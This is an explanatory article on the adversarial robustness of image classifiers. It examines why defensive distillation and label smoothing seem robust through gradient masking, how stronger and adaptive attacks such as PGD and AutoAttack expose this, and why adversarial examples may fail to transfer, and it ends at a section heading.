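Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) come closest to an explanation in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They distilled networks at T = 50 and inspected the FGSM examples made from the networks' own gradients. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a similar dataset of letters, most of these examples were identical to the original images, so they could not have fooled any network.

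Ross and Doshi-Velez then tried a targeted version, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class t instead of raising the loss for the correct class y. The distilled networks proved as vulnerable as the others. The formula for the gradient shows why. The targeted loss is −log p_t, and its gradient is

∇L_t = Σ_k p_k ∇z_k − ∇z_t

On a saturated network, p_y is nearly 1 and every other probability is nearly 0, so the targeted gradient reduces to ∇z_y − ∇z_t. This is the full gradient of the logit gap between y and t, and the enlarged logits make it larger. Consistent with this, Ross and Doshi-Velez found very large targeted gradients on distilled networks. An attacker can therefore avoid the zero gradients by changing the loss, without dividing the logits by T.

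This makes Carlini and Wagner's observation harder to interpret, because they define FGSM in its targeted form. Their gradients should not have vanished unless their code rounded p_t to zero before taking its logarithm. The targeted attack was also weak on their undistilled MNIST network, where it reached a randomly chosen class only 42% of the time and never reached the hardest one. Some of its failure on distilled networks may therefore be due to the usual weakness of single-step attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez did not test division by T, and there appears to be no published explanation of why FGSM still fails after that division.

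An attacker can overcome defensive distillation by repeating the FGSM step enough times. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), 50 iterations were not enough against distilled networks, but 250 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on MNIST reached 100% success. Stopping at 50 would have overstated the networks' robustness.

Distillation still looks strong when it is tested against attacks that aren't adapted to it. *TEAM* (2020) reports that distillation is very effective against FGSM, DeepFool and the saliency attack, but adds little protection against a new attack that doesn't rely on the gradient that distillation shrinks.

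### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it

Carlini and Wagner recommend finding out why an attack fails on a new defence. With distillation, it failed for a superficial reason, and a single division fixed the attack. Carlini and Wagner also recommend testing the defended network with a strong attack and checking whether high-confidence adversarial examples transfer to it from an undefended network.

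Two years later, many new defences had the same flaw. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

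The study divides obfuscated gradients into three types, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same division. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, stochastic gradients vary because the defence is random, and exploding or vanishing gradients come from very deep computations. Distillation was not among the nine defences. Its gradients vanish because of numerical instability rather than depth, so they fit the description of shattered gradients better.

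One of the nine, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Small changes in a pixel usually leave the string unchanged, so there is no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Dividing a distilled network's logits by T is similar, in that the attacker gets usable gradients from a modified version of the network and uses them to attack the original. Without adversarial training, the encoded network had kept 50% accuracy under its designers' attack at an L∞ limit of 0.031, but it kept only 1% under the new attack at half that limit.

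Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masked gradients, and distillation shows at least two. The first is that allowing a larger change doesn't help the attacker. Raising FGSM's ε, for example, has no effect when the gradient is zero. The second is that an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures, even though it could replace each one with a picture from another class. Carlini and Wagner found that the earlier attacks failed on distilled networks even without a limit. The other signs are single-step attacks that beat iterative ones, attacks without gradients that beat white-box ones, and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. A defence can pass all of these checks and still mask its gradients, so they don't replace an adaptive attack.

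Athalye and colleagues recommend designing the adaptive attack after the defence is final, and redesigning it if the defence changes. They also recommend running several attacks and keeping the most successful one for each picture. Suppose one attack fools a network on half of the test pictures and another fools it on the other half. The network has 50% accuracy against either attack alone, but 0% against an attacker who tries both.

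Some defences survive this kind of testing. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which kept 47% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.031. On Carlini and Wagner's distilled CIFAR-10 network, a mean change of 0.023 was enough to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong target class.

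## How does label smoothing change outputs and gradients?

Label smoothing also trains a network on soft labels, but it needs no teacher and no second round of training. The trainer chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and mixes each ordinary label with the uniform distribution. With K classes, the target for class k is

q_k = (1 − α) · [k = y] + α/K

where the square bracket equals 1 for the correct class y and 0 for the others. The correct class therefore gets 1 − α + α/K and each wrong class gets α/K. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01.

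Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) to reduce overfitting, not to stop attacks. They argued that labels that assign all probability to one class make a network overconfident. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing with α = 0.1 lowered the error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%. According to Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019), Warde-Farley and Goodfellow first reported in 2016 that smoothing also makes networks harder to attack. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow used it as a replacement for defensive distillation that takes less computation.

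### The gap that training aims for

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit z_k is p_k − q_k, the predicted probability minus the target, so it is zero only when the two match. With one-class labels they never match exactly, because the target for a wrong class is zero and softmax probabilities are always positive. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) derives the gradients under smoothing separately for the correct class and the wrong ones. For a wrong class the derivative is p_k − α/K, so training lowers that class's logit when its probability is above α/K and raises it when the probability is below.

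At the balance point, the logit gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two targets:

z_y − z_k = ln(q_y / q_k) = ln[ (1 − α + α/K) / (α/K) ]

For ten classes and α = 0.1, the optimal gap between the correct class's logit and the others is ln 91, or about 4.5. At α = 0.9, the targets are 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each other class, and the gap falls to about 0.75. The gap grows with the number of classes, so at α = 0.1 it is 9.1 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

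Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, reach the same condition by rewriting the loss in terms of logit gaps:

L_smooth = L + (α/K) Σ_{k≠y} (z_y − z_k)

The ordinary loss L falls as the gaps between the correct class's logit and the others widen, while the term added by label smoothing rises. Their sum is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by the same amount. Fu and colleagues measured the approximate range of the logits in trained networks, and it agrees well with the formula.

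| α | Target, correct class | Target, each wrong class | Optimal gap (ten classes) | Measured range of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no limit | −5.00 to 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.5 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.4 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

The formula fixes only the gaps between logits, but the logits also tend to add up to about zero. The derivatives p_k − q_k sum to zero across the classes, so the gradient does not push all the logits up or down together. At α = 0.9, a gap of 0.75 and a sum of zero put the correct logit at 0.67 and each wrong one at −0.075, very close to the ends of the measured range.

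The gaps are equal because the smoothing distribution is uniform. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) prove in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* that moving weight α from the correct class to any other distribution adds a penalty on some combination of logit gaps. For example, if all the moved weight goes to the most likely wrong class, the penalty applies only to the gap between the correct class and that class.

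Defensive distillation has the opposite effect, since it enlarges the logits and sharpens the outputs. The difference comes from the temperature rather than the softness of the labels, because a teacher's labels can be just as flat. Training a network on α = 0.9 labels at T = 100 would give an optimal logit gap of 75, compared with 0.75 at T = 1. Ordinary label smoothing uses T = 1 for both training and inference, so it doesn't saturate the softmax.

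A little smoothing can bring a network's confidence closer to its accuracy. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, measured the average gap between the two on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Smoothing with α = 0.05 reduced the gap from 0.150 to 0.024. Dividing the logits of a network trained without smoothing by 1.9 reduced it to 0.021 without changing any predictions. Heavy smoothing makes confidence much too low. With α = 0.9, Fu and colleagues' network had a training target of 19% confidence, but it classified 94.74% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

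### What uniform labels leave out

Smoothing also changes the layer below the logits. Each logit is the product of that layer's output h and a set of weights w_k, which Müller and colleagues treat as a template for class k. The squared distance between the two is

‖h − w_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 h·w_k + ‖w_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class and the last is usually similar, so a larger logit means that h is closer to the template. If the wrong classes all have equal logits, h must be about equally far from all of their templates.

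Müller and colleagues took three classes at a time and projected the layer's outputs onto the plane through the three classes' templates. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training produced broad clusters, while smoothing with α = 0.1 produced tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. Accuracy hardly changed (86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it). On ImageNet, they compared two breeds of poodle with a fish, the tench. After ordinary training, the images varied continuously between the poodles and the fish, so a poodle image's position showed how much it resembled a tench. Smoothing erased nearly all of this information.

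They also estimated how much information the difference between two logits gives about which training image was the input. For the 600 images in the test, the highest possible value was log 600, or 6.4. With smoothing, the estimate fell to slightly above log 2, or 0.69, which is the value when the difference shows only which of the two classes an image belongs to.

This loss of information makes a smoothed network a poor teacher. On MNIST, a teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher error rate than the other teacher's student (0.91% against 0.74%). *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduces the tight clusters but disputes that their only effect is to lose information. Smoothing also moved the clusters of two similar classes further apart, which makes those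 classes easier to distinguish.

Label smoothing gives every 7 the same target, so a smoothed label contains no more information than the ordinary label. A teacher's soft labels can differ from one 7 to the next.

### Where the gradient points

An attacker normally tries to raise the ordinary cross-entropy loss, even against a smoothed network. The smoothed loss would be a bad choice, since its gradient is zero wherever the probabilities match the training targets.The gradient of the ordinary loss is the sum of p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y) over the wrong classes. On an ordinary network, the closest rival usually dominates this sum, because the weights p_k grow exponentially with the logits. A rival that is 5 logits ahead of another gets 148 times its weight. On a perfectly smoothed network every wrong class has p_k = α/K, and the sum becomes

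∇L = ((K − 1)α/K) · (∇z̄ − ∇z_y)

where z̄ is the average of the wrong logits. The gradient is far from zero, since the factor in front is 0.81 for ten classes and α = 0.9. But it now points towards the average rival, and the average rival isn't a class the network can predict.

Suppose a picture of a cat has a gap of 1 to both dog and fox. Raising one pixel by one unit narrows the dog gap by 1 and widens the fox gap by 1. Raising a second pixel by one unit narrows both gaps by 0.3. The first pixel's effects cancel out in the averaged gradient, so the attack changes only the second pixel and has to raise it by 3.3 units to reach the boundary. An attack aimed at "dog" would use both pixels and reach the boundary at an L2 distance of 0.96.

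A repeated attack can adjust its direction between steps, because a rival class gains weight once it pulls ahead of the other rivals. How well this works depends on α. Suppose one rival has just caught up with the correct class while the other eight are as far behind as they were at the start. At α = 0.1, the leading rival has 92% of the rivals' total weight, so the attack aims almost entirely at it. At α = 0.9, it has only 21%.

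These figures assume that the network matches its targets exactly. It matches them more closely on training images than on new ones, where Müller and colleagues found that the clusters spread out. The wrong classes will then have unequal weights, and the gradient will point more towards some of them than others.

Fu and colleagues' analysis supports this argument's claim that smoothing equalises the gaps, but they don't derive the averaged direction. They instead use a one-dimensional example in which smoothing flattens the logit curves and moves their crossing points further apart, so an attack that lowers the correct logit may not reach a crossing within its perturbation limit.

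Their experiments also show that averaging can't be the whole explanation. The margin loss, max_{k≠y} z_k − z_y, uses only the wrong class with the highest logit, so it involves no averaging. If averaging were the main obstacle, PGD should do much better with this loss, but the network's accuracy was 74.10% with it and 74.83% with cross-entropy. Trying different wrong classes over 18 restarts lowered accuracy to 25.02%. The choice of class may therefore matter, though the restarts could also account for some of the drop. When the logit gaps are nearly equal, the wrong class with the highest logit isn't necessarily the one with the closest boundary.

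The explanation in *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) also covers the margin loss. The gradient of this loss has two parts, one that raises the rival class's logit and one that lowers the correct class's logit. If the second part is much larger, it can send the attack the wrong way. In the paper's example, the correct class's logit falls steeply to the right, while the rival's logit rises gently to the left. The attack goes right and fails, although an adversarial example lies on the left.

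Ma and colleagues suggest that smoothing causes this imbalance because it makes the logits of the wrong classes uniform, which shrinks their gradients. They measure the imbalance on the pixels where the two parts disagree, as the ratio of the total gradient where one part outweighs the other to the total where the reverse holds. Training with α = 0.5 raised this ratio on CIFAR-10, especially in a network without adversarial training.

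If the logits always sum to zero, the average wrong logit is −z_y/(K − 1), so its gradient is a small multiple of −∇z_y. A cross-entropy attack that follows this averaged gradient therefore only lowers the correct logit, regardless of which class might replace it. Consistent with this, Ma and colleagues also found that attacking the cross-entropy loss worked about as well as simply lowering z_y on four defended networks with highly imbalanced gradients, three of them trained with label smoothing. On these networks, raising only the highest wrong logit worked better than attacking the full margin loss.

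Fu and colleagues think imbalance is too sweeping an explanation, but they acknowledge that they haven't found the cause. The averaging and imbalance arguments both imply that the attack will be misdirected, but not that the decision boundary has moved.

### Why small logits aren't enough

Shrinking every logit by the same factor doesn't move the decision boundary, any more than enlarging them all does. What matters is the size of the logit gap relative to its gradient. To first order, the distance from a picture to the boundary with class k is

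distance ≈ (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖

For an L∞ limit, the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, because an attack that moves every pixel by ε reduces the gap by ε times that sum. If the gap is 5 and the sum is 50, the boundary is about 0.1 away.

Goibert and Dohmatob conclude that smoothing improves robustness by shrinking the gradient. They write that an attack of size ε succeeds if ε is at least 1/‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖, which leaves out the gap between the logits z_y and z_k. By that formula, dividing all the logits by ten would make a network ten times as robust without changing any of its decisions.

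Shafahi and colleagues use the full ratio, and tested it by predicting which pictures a network would still classify correctly after a one-step attack. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the predicted accuracy was 54.97% and the measured accuracy was 56.22% with the cross-entropy loss. The prediction was much worse on MNIST (56.73% predicted, 95.25% measured), where the larger changes to the pictures make the linear approximation less accurate.

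The network can raise the ratio by widening the logit gap, shrinking the gradients of the logits, or aligning the gradients of the correct and wrong classes. Alignment helps because an attacker then can't lower the correct logit without also lowering the rival's. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrows the gap but shrinks the gradients much more, so the boundary ends up further from the input. They wondered whether forcing the logits to be small would shrink the gradients in the same way.

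### Pulling the logits towards zero

Besides label smoothing, they tried logit squeezing, which adds a penalty on the size of the logits to the training loss:

L + β‖z‖

Here ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared logits in a training batch, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Smoothing sets a target for each gap between logits, whereas squeezing pulls every logit towards zero, so only the cross-entropy loss keeps the classes apart.

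Other defences can shrink logits unintentionally. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between a picture's logits and those of its adversarial version. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, point out that a network can reduce this penalty by shrinking all its logits. If every logit shares a scale factor γ, the penalty is ½γ²(a − b)², where a and b are the unscaled logits of the two pictures. Its derivative with respect to γ is γ(a − b)², so minimising the penalty always pushes the scale towards zero.

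On CIFAR-10, pairing reduced the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. When Summers and Dinneen added logit squeezing to ordinary adversarial training, they recovered slightly more than half of pairing's benefit. Adding it to a network that already used pairing made the network less robust.

They then trained a network with label smoothing and no adversarial examples, putting 0.75 of the weight on the wrong classes (α = 0.83). The range of the logits fell from roughly 20 to 1.2, close to the optimal gap of 1.1. They call the exact mechanism "elusive" but suggest that such consistent logits may contribute to robustness. The smaller range alone can't show that they do, because the gradients could have shrunk in proportion, leaving the decision boundary where it was.

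Shafahi and colleagues measured both parts of the ratio, the logit gap and the gradient difference, on MNIST. Smoothing alone at α = 0.75 shrank the gradient difference, but the logit gap fell so much that the estimated distance also fell slightly. Logit squeezing alone also lowered the ratio. The ratio rose considerably only when they added random Gaussian noise to the training images. Smoothing with noise made the gradients much smaller and better aligned, while squeezing with noise shrank the gradients and widened the logit gap.

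Shafahi and colleagues explain that smoothing and squeezing control the logits only on the training images, and that adding noise extends this control to nearby images. The formula for the optimal gap suggests why the combination works. At α = 0.75, the target gap is about 1.5 for the original image and every noisy copy, so the gap has to stay nearly constant around the image, which requires a small gradient. Noise without smoothing sets no such target, so the network can compensate for the noise by widening the gap. They observed that noise alone widened the gap and reduced the gradient difference only slightly.

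## Is the robustness that label smoothing shows real?

If label smoothing only misdirects the gradient, a smoothed network should resist quick attacks and fail against thorough ones. The two earliest tests fit this pattern, although in 2016 they seemed to contradict each other.

Papernot and colleagues retrained their MNIST network on fixed soft labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others (roughly α = 0.1). The saliency attack still succeeded 86.00% of the time, compared with 95.89% on the ordinary network and less than 1% on the distilled one. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow found in their 2016 chapter *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* that smoothing gave partial resistance to FGSM. Papernot and colleagues suggested that both results could be right, because smoothing might stop a fast one-step attack but not a more powerful iterative one.

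The distilled network's advantage has been attributed to the extra information in the teacher's probabilities, but the temperature explains it better, since distillation at T = 1 gave almost no protection. A network smoothed at α = 0.1 has a logit gap of about 4.5, so its probabilities stay well above zero and give the saliency attack usable derivatives. That attack also targets one class at a time, so it avoids the averaging over rival classes that can mislead FGSM.

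Summers and Dinneen saw a similar difference between FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10. Moving 1% of each label's weight to the wrong classes raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, but accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually as they increased the smoothing. They also cite an earlier experiment on ImageNet in which a little smoothing made a network about one percentage point less robust.

### Strong results against short attacks

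Goibert and Dohmatob tested uniform smoothing and three variants. One variant gives all the weight taken from the correct class to the most likely wrong class, another gives it all to the least likely one, and the third spreads it so that less likely classes get more. The four performed similarly overall, though the two that favour unlikely classes did somewhat better.

Their most impressive results were against an iterated version of FGSM that starts at the original image. On MNIST, with an L∞ limit of 0.2, a small network with uniform smoothing at α = 0.005 kept 81.7% accuracy, compared with 11.4% for an ordinary network and 94.0% for an adversarially trained one. When they doubled the limit to 0.4, the ordinary network fell to zero and the adversarially trained one to 49.8%, but the smoothed network still had 81.5%.

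Doubling the limit on pixel changes barely improved the attack, which is one of the warning signs of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues list. At a limit of 0.4, an attacker can raise every black pixel to 0.4 and lower every white one to 0.6, which removes four-fifths of the contrast. With that much room, something other than the limit was probably making the attack fail.

Shafahi and colleagues tested smoothing alone on MNIST, using 40 steps of PGD from random starting points with a limit of 0.3. Accuracy fell to 0.00% at α = 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95, whereas Goibert and Dohmatob's network with α = 0.1 had kept 68.9% at the larger limit of 0.4. The two tests used different networks and different starting points. Training shapes the logits most directly at the images themselves, so an attack that starts exactly there may be the easiest to misdirect.

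Carlini and Wagner's attack was also much more effective on Goibert and Dohmatob's MNIST networks. Uniform smoothing left between 2.2% and 5.8% accuracy, depending on α, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary network and 44.2% for the adversarially trained one. Goibert and Dohmatob couldn't limit the size of the change in this attack, so a picture may survive it only because the search failed. On CIFAR-10, a larger network smoothed at α = 0.4 kept 15.9% accuracy, but they acknowledge in a footnote that they used too few iterations there and that more would have broken the models.

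### Longer searches

Summers and Dinneen compared an ordinary network, a smoothed one and an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10 under increasingly long attacks, with an L∞ limit of 0.03. The last row uses SPSA, which estimates gradients from changes in the outputs instead of taking them from the network. They ran SPSA on 1,000 pictures to save time.

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, smoothed | Accuracy, adversarially trained |
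|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 86.9% | 75.8% |
| FGSM | 6.1% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 0.0% | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.0% | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 34.4% | 45.3% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 0.0% | 7.2% | 45.2% |
| SPSA | 0.0% | 8.9% | 45.4% |

Label smoothing looks better than adversarial training against FGSM and barely reduces accuracy on unaltered images. But the smoothed network loses most of that robustness after 1,000 steps of PGD, while the adversarially trained network barely changes after step 20. SPSA was also a much stronger attack on the smoothed network than 20-step PGD, even though PGD used the exact gradients, so the 34.4% overstates the network's robustness.

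The remaining 7.2% could be a small real gain, or an even longer attack might remove it. Summers and Dinneen conclude that smoothing provides mild worst-case robustness and mainly makes adversarial examples harder to find. On other datasets, a short attack of twenty PGD steps was enough to reduce the accuracy of smoothed networks to 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 1.3% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

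### Better steps and starting points

An attacker may not need 1,000 steps. Fu and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network with α = 0.9, the value that gave the highest accuracy under PGD. They attacked it in several ways with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and compared it with a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method.

| Attack | Accuracy, smoothed | Accuracy, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
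| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| PGD, 18 restarts with different target classes | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| APGD with the cross-entropy loss | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD, 20 restarts from diversified outputs | 0.15% | 49.13% |

Another warning sign is that the smoothed network did better against 20 steps of PGD than against one step of FGSM. Fu and colleagues used smaller steps when they used more of them, and they suggest that a large step can carry the attack past a misleading direction. Results from *APGD*, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, support this. APGD reduced accuracy to 6.86% with the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary PGD. That loss therefore contains enough information for an attack to find most of the adversarial examples, provided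 that its step sizes are well chosen.

The most successful attack begins each restart at a point where the network gives a different pattern of outputs. To get there, it moves the picture in a direction that shifts the logits in a randomly chosen way. It then runs 20 steps of PGD on the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. The network classified only 0.15% of the test pictures correctly in all 20 restarts.

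The starting point also mattered for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. At a limit of about 0.55, the smoothed network kept 37.83% accuracy when Fu and colleagues started the attack from the original picture, but only 8.49% when they started it from an all-black picture. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by only about one point, from 43.14% to 42.12%.

These results rule out substantial robustness at 8/255, since nearly every picture had an adversarial example within that distance, but smoothing could still have moved the boundary slightly. If it doubled the distance to the nearest adversarial example from 1/255 to 2/255, the network would still score close to zero at 8/255. Tests at smaller limits could detect such a gain. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to show how accuracy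 declines as the permitted change grows. Running the same series on a smoothed network and one retrained without smoothing would show whether smoothing produces a small gain or none.

### Smoothing combined with noise

The robustness from combining smoothing with noise is more likely to be real than the robustness from smoothing alone, because in linear estimates the combination raises the ratio of the logit gap to its gradient. On MNIST, Shafahi and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the training images and smoothed the labels at α = 0.5. The network kept 79.12% accuracy under the same 40-step PGD attack that had reduced the accuracy of networks trained with smoothing alone to zero. Noise alone gave about 11%. Longer training also helped, and their best smoothed network reached 83.60%, though Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 93.20%.

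They base their claim to outperform adversarial training on results from CIFAR-10. The accuracy of over 73% in their introduction is for adversarial examples crafted on another network. When they attacked the smoothed networks directly, with 20 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy was much lower and depended heavily on the loss they used.

| Network | Accuracy, cross-entropy loss | Accuracy, logit-gap loss |
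|---|---|---|
| Smoothing at α = 0.95, noise of 30 brightness levels | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Smoothing at α = 0.95, noise of 40 levels, longer training | 46.82% | 19.27% |
| Smoothing at α = 0.8, noise of 30 levels, longer training | 43.51% | 42.96% |
| Adversarial training | 45.84% | 46.90% |

An attacker can try both losses, so the lower figure in each row matters. By that measure, none of the 15 smoothed CIFAR-10 networks beat adversarial training, and the best had 42.96% accuracy. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by more than 27 points on one smoothed network but changed it by only about one point on the adversarially trained network. The averaging argument predicts such a large drop for very heavy smoothing, since the logit-gap loss always uses a single rival class.

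Shafahi and colleagues checked for masked gradients, but they ran their strongest attacks only on a network trained with logit squeezing and noise. It passed one of Athalye and colleagues' tests, since its accuracy fell to zero when the attack could change the picture without limit. Nine random restarts lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy under the logit-gap loss from 49.73% to 40.94%, and they concede that the network was then less robust than the adversarially trained one. A network trained with label smoothing and noise might be as robust as this one or much less robust.

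Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that combining noise with label smoothing doesn't make a network more robust. They assume that a robust network's loss should curve little around each picture, and use this rather than accuracy under attack to measure both the strength of adversarial examples and the robustness of the network. They also developed a test for masked gradients based on black-box attacks, which don't use the target's gradients. Some falsely robust models performed up to 32% worse than in earlier evaluations. Shafahi and colleagues' figures don't require so harsh a verdict, since the squeezed network was still about 41% accurate after 1,000 steps. Some of the benefit of noise may be real even if smoothing makes it look larger.

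### How AutoAttack exposes masking

By 2020, researchers knew that an attack with a badly chosen step size or loss could make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein addressed this with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

The first attack is APGD with the cross-entropy loss, which Fu and colleagues used. The second is APGD with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, called the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

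DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For a picture of a cat with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67. If training multiplies all the logits by 100, the loss is −200/300, which is still −0.67. Its gradient doesn't change either, so an attacker who uses this loss against a distilled network doesn't have to know the temperature or divide the logits by it.

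Ordinary training can cause the same problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies networks that read marks on ballots and finds that they often give one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1. The gradients then round to zero, and a modified DLR loss restores them. The standard DLR loss must be modified because it uses the third-largest logit, which doesn't exist when there are only two classes.

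Smoothed networks have small logits, so scale isn't what protects them. On a perfectly smoothed network, every wrong class has the same logit, which makes the DLR loss exactly −1. Its gradient is then

(∇z_(2) − ∇z_(3)) / (z_y − z_(2))

for whichever two rivals rank second and third. The correct class has dropped out, so the first step pushes one rival ahead of another instead of heading for the boundary. This could waste a step, but it also breaks the tie. Once one rival leads, lowering the correct logit raises the loss as well. The DLR loss is therefore a less obvious remedy for smoothing than for distillation, and AutoAttack's variety matters more.

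Its third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients, so misdirected or vanishing gradients can't affect it. It makes random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* cites Square as a reason to trust its own results, because masked gradients are unlikely to inflate a score that includes this attack.

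Comparing the four attacks also helps test for gradient masking, because Square should normally fool the network less often than the three that use gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports this order for its own adversarially trained network and takes it as evidence against masking.

According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), testing defences on AutoAttack has become an "unwritten rule". Fu and colleagues label one column of their results as AutoAttack but used only the first of its four components. That component left their smoothed network with 6.86% accuracy, and adding the other three could not raise that figure.

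Low accuracy under AutoAttack shows that a network is vulnerable, but high accuracy is weaker evidence that it is robust. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov (2025) masked classifiers' gradients by putting a small convolutional network in front of them. Square and other attacks that don't use gradients could still work against a single such model, so Boytsov combined several into a randomized ensemble, which defeats those attacks too. With an adversarially trained classifier behind the front end, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. A label-smoothed network that passed AutoAttack would still need to be tested with an adaptive attack.

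*DeepTrust* (2025) tests a form of label smoothing outside image classification, on an Android malware detector. The attacker alters the features of a malicious app to make the detector classify it as harmless. The soft labels mix the true label with the predictions of a random forest instead of a uniform distribution. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2 on those predictions made the detector more robust, while high weights made it less robust. The comparison is better controlled than most, because the smoothed and unsmoothed networks had the same architecture, initial weights and training settings. But a gain against one family of attacks could still mean only that those attacks work less well on smoothed outputs.

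### Smoothing inside adversarial training

Some defenders use soft labels to improve adversarial training rather than replace it. Summers and Dinneen combined adversarial training with modest label smoothing, a version of logit pairing, and mixup, which trains the network on blends of two pictures and their labels. On CIFAR-10, the combination kept 51.1% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD, compared with 45.2% for adversarial training alone. Under SPSA, the accuracies were 47.9% and 45.4%, which reduced the lead from 5.9 points to 2.5.

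Summers and Dinneen infer that the combination probably masks gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD can't detect, but that some of the gain is real. It is less certain than they suggest that any of the gain is real. With 1,000 test images, each SPSA figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a lead of 2.5 points could be partly due to chance. They also changed several things at once, so the contribution of label smoothing alone is unknown. The combination lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.8% to 68.5%.

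*Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether label smoothing can cause gradient masking in adversarially trained networks. Ma and colleagues' findings on imbalanced gradients make this a reasonable concern. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that PGD will measure such a network's robustness correctly, because the attack used in training can fail in the same way as the one used in testing.

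Soft labels don't always have this effect. *LTD* (2021) adds a teacher's soft labels to existing forms of adversarial training, with a relatively low temperature for the teacher and a fixed one for the student. The student runs at the temperature it trained at, so it avoids the temperature change that saturates a defensively distilled network. The paper reports robust accuracy of 58.19% on CIFAR-10, 31.13% on CIFAR-100 and 42.08% on ImageNet, without extra training data. These networks also trained on adversarial examples, so the figures can't show that soft labels alone provide robustness.

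## Why can an example that fools the original model fail on a retrained one?

Gradient masking can't explain the failure, because a transfer attacker uses only the source model's gradients, so the target's gradients don't affect the result. For example, multiplying a network's logits by 100 makes its gradients vanish but doesn't change which class it predicts, so any example that fooled it before still fools it.

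Suppose an attacker changes a picture x into x′, which fools the source model. According to *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021), the example transfers if x and x′ lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary in the target model, and fails if they don't. So if x′ fools the original model but not the retrained one, the two models must have different boundaries near x and x′.

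Retraining might move the boundary away from x′ but closer to x in some other direction. The retrained model would then correctly classify the examples made for the original model, but have just as many adversarial examples of its own. A low transfer rate is therefore evidence that the boundary has moved, but not that the retrained model is harder to fool.

### A linear model of transfer

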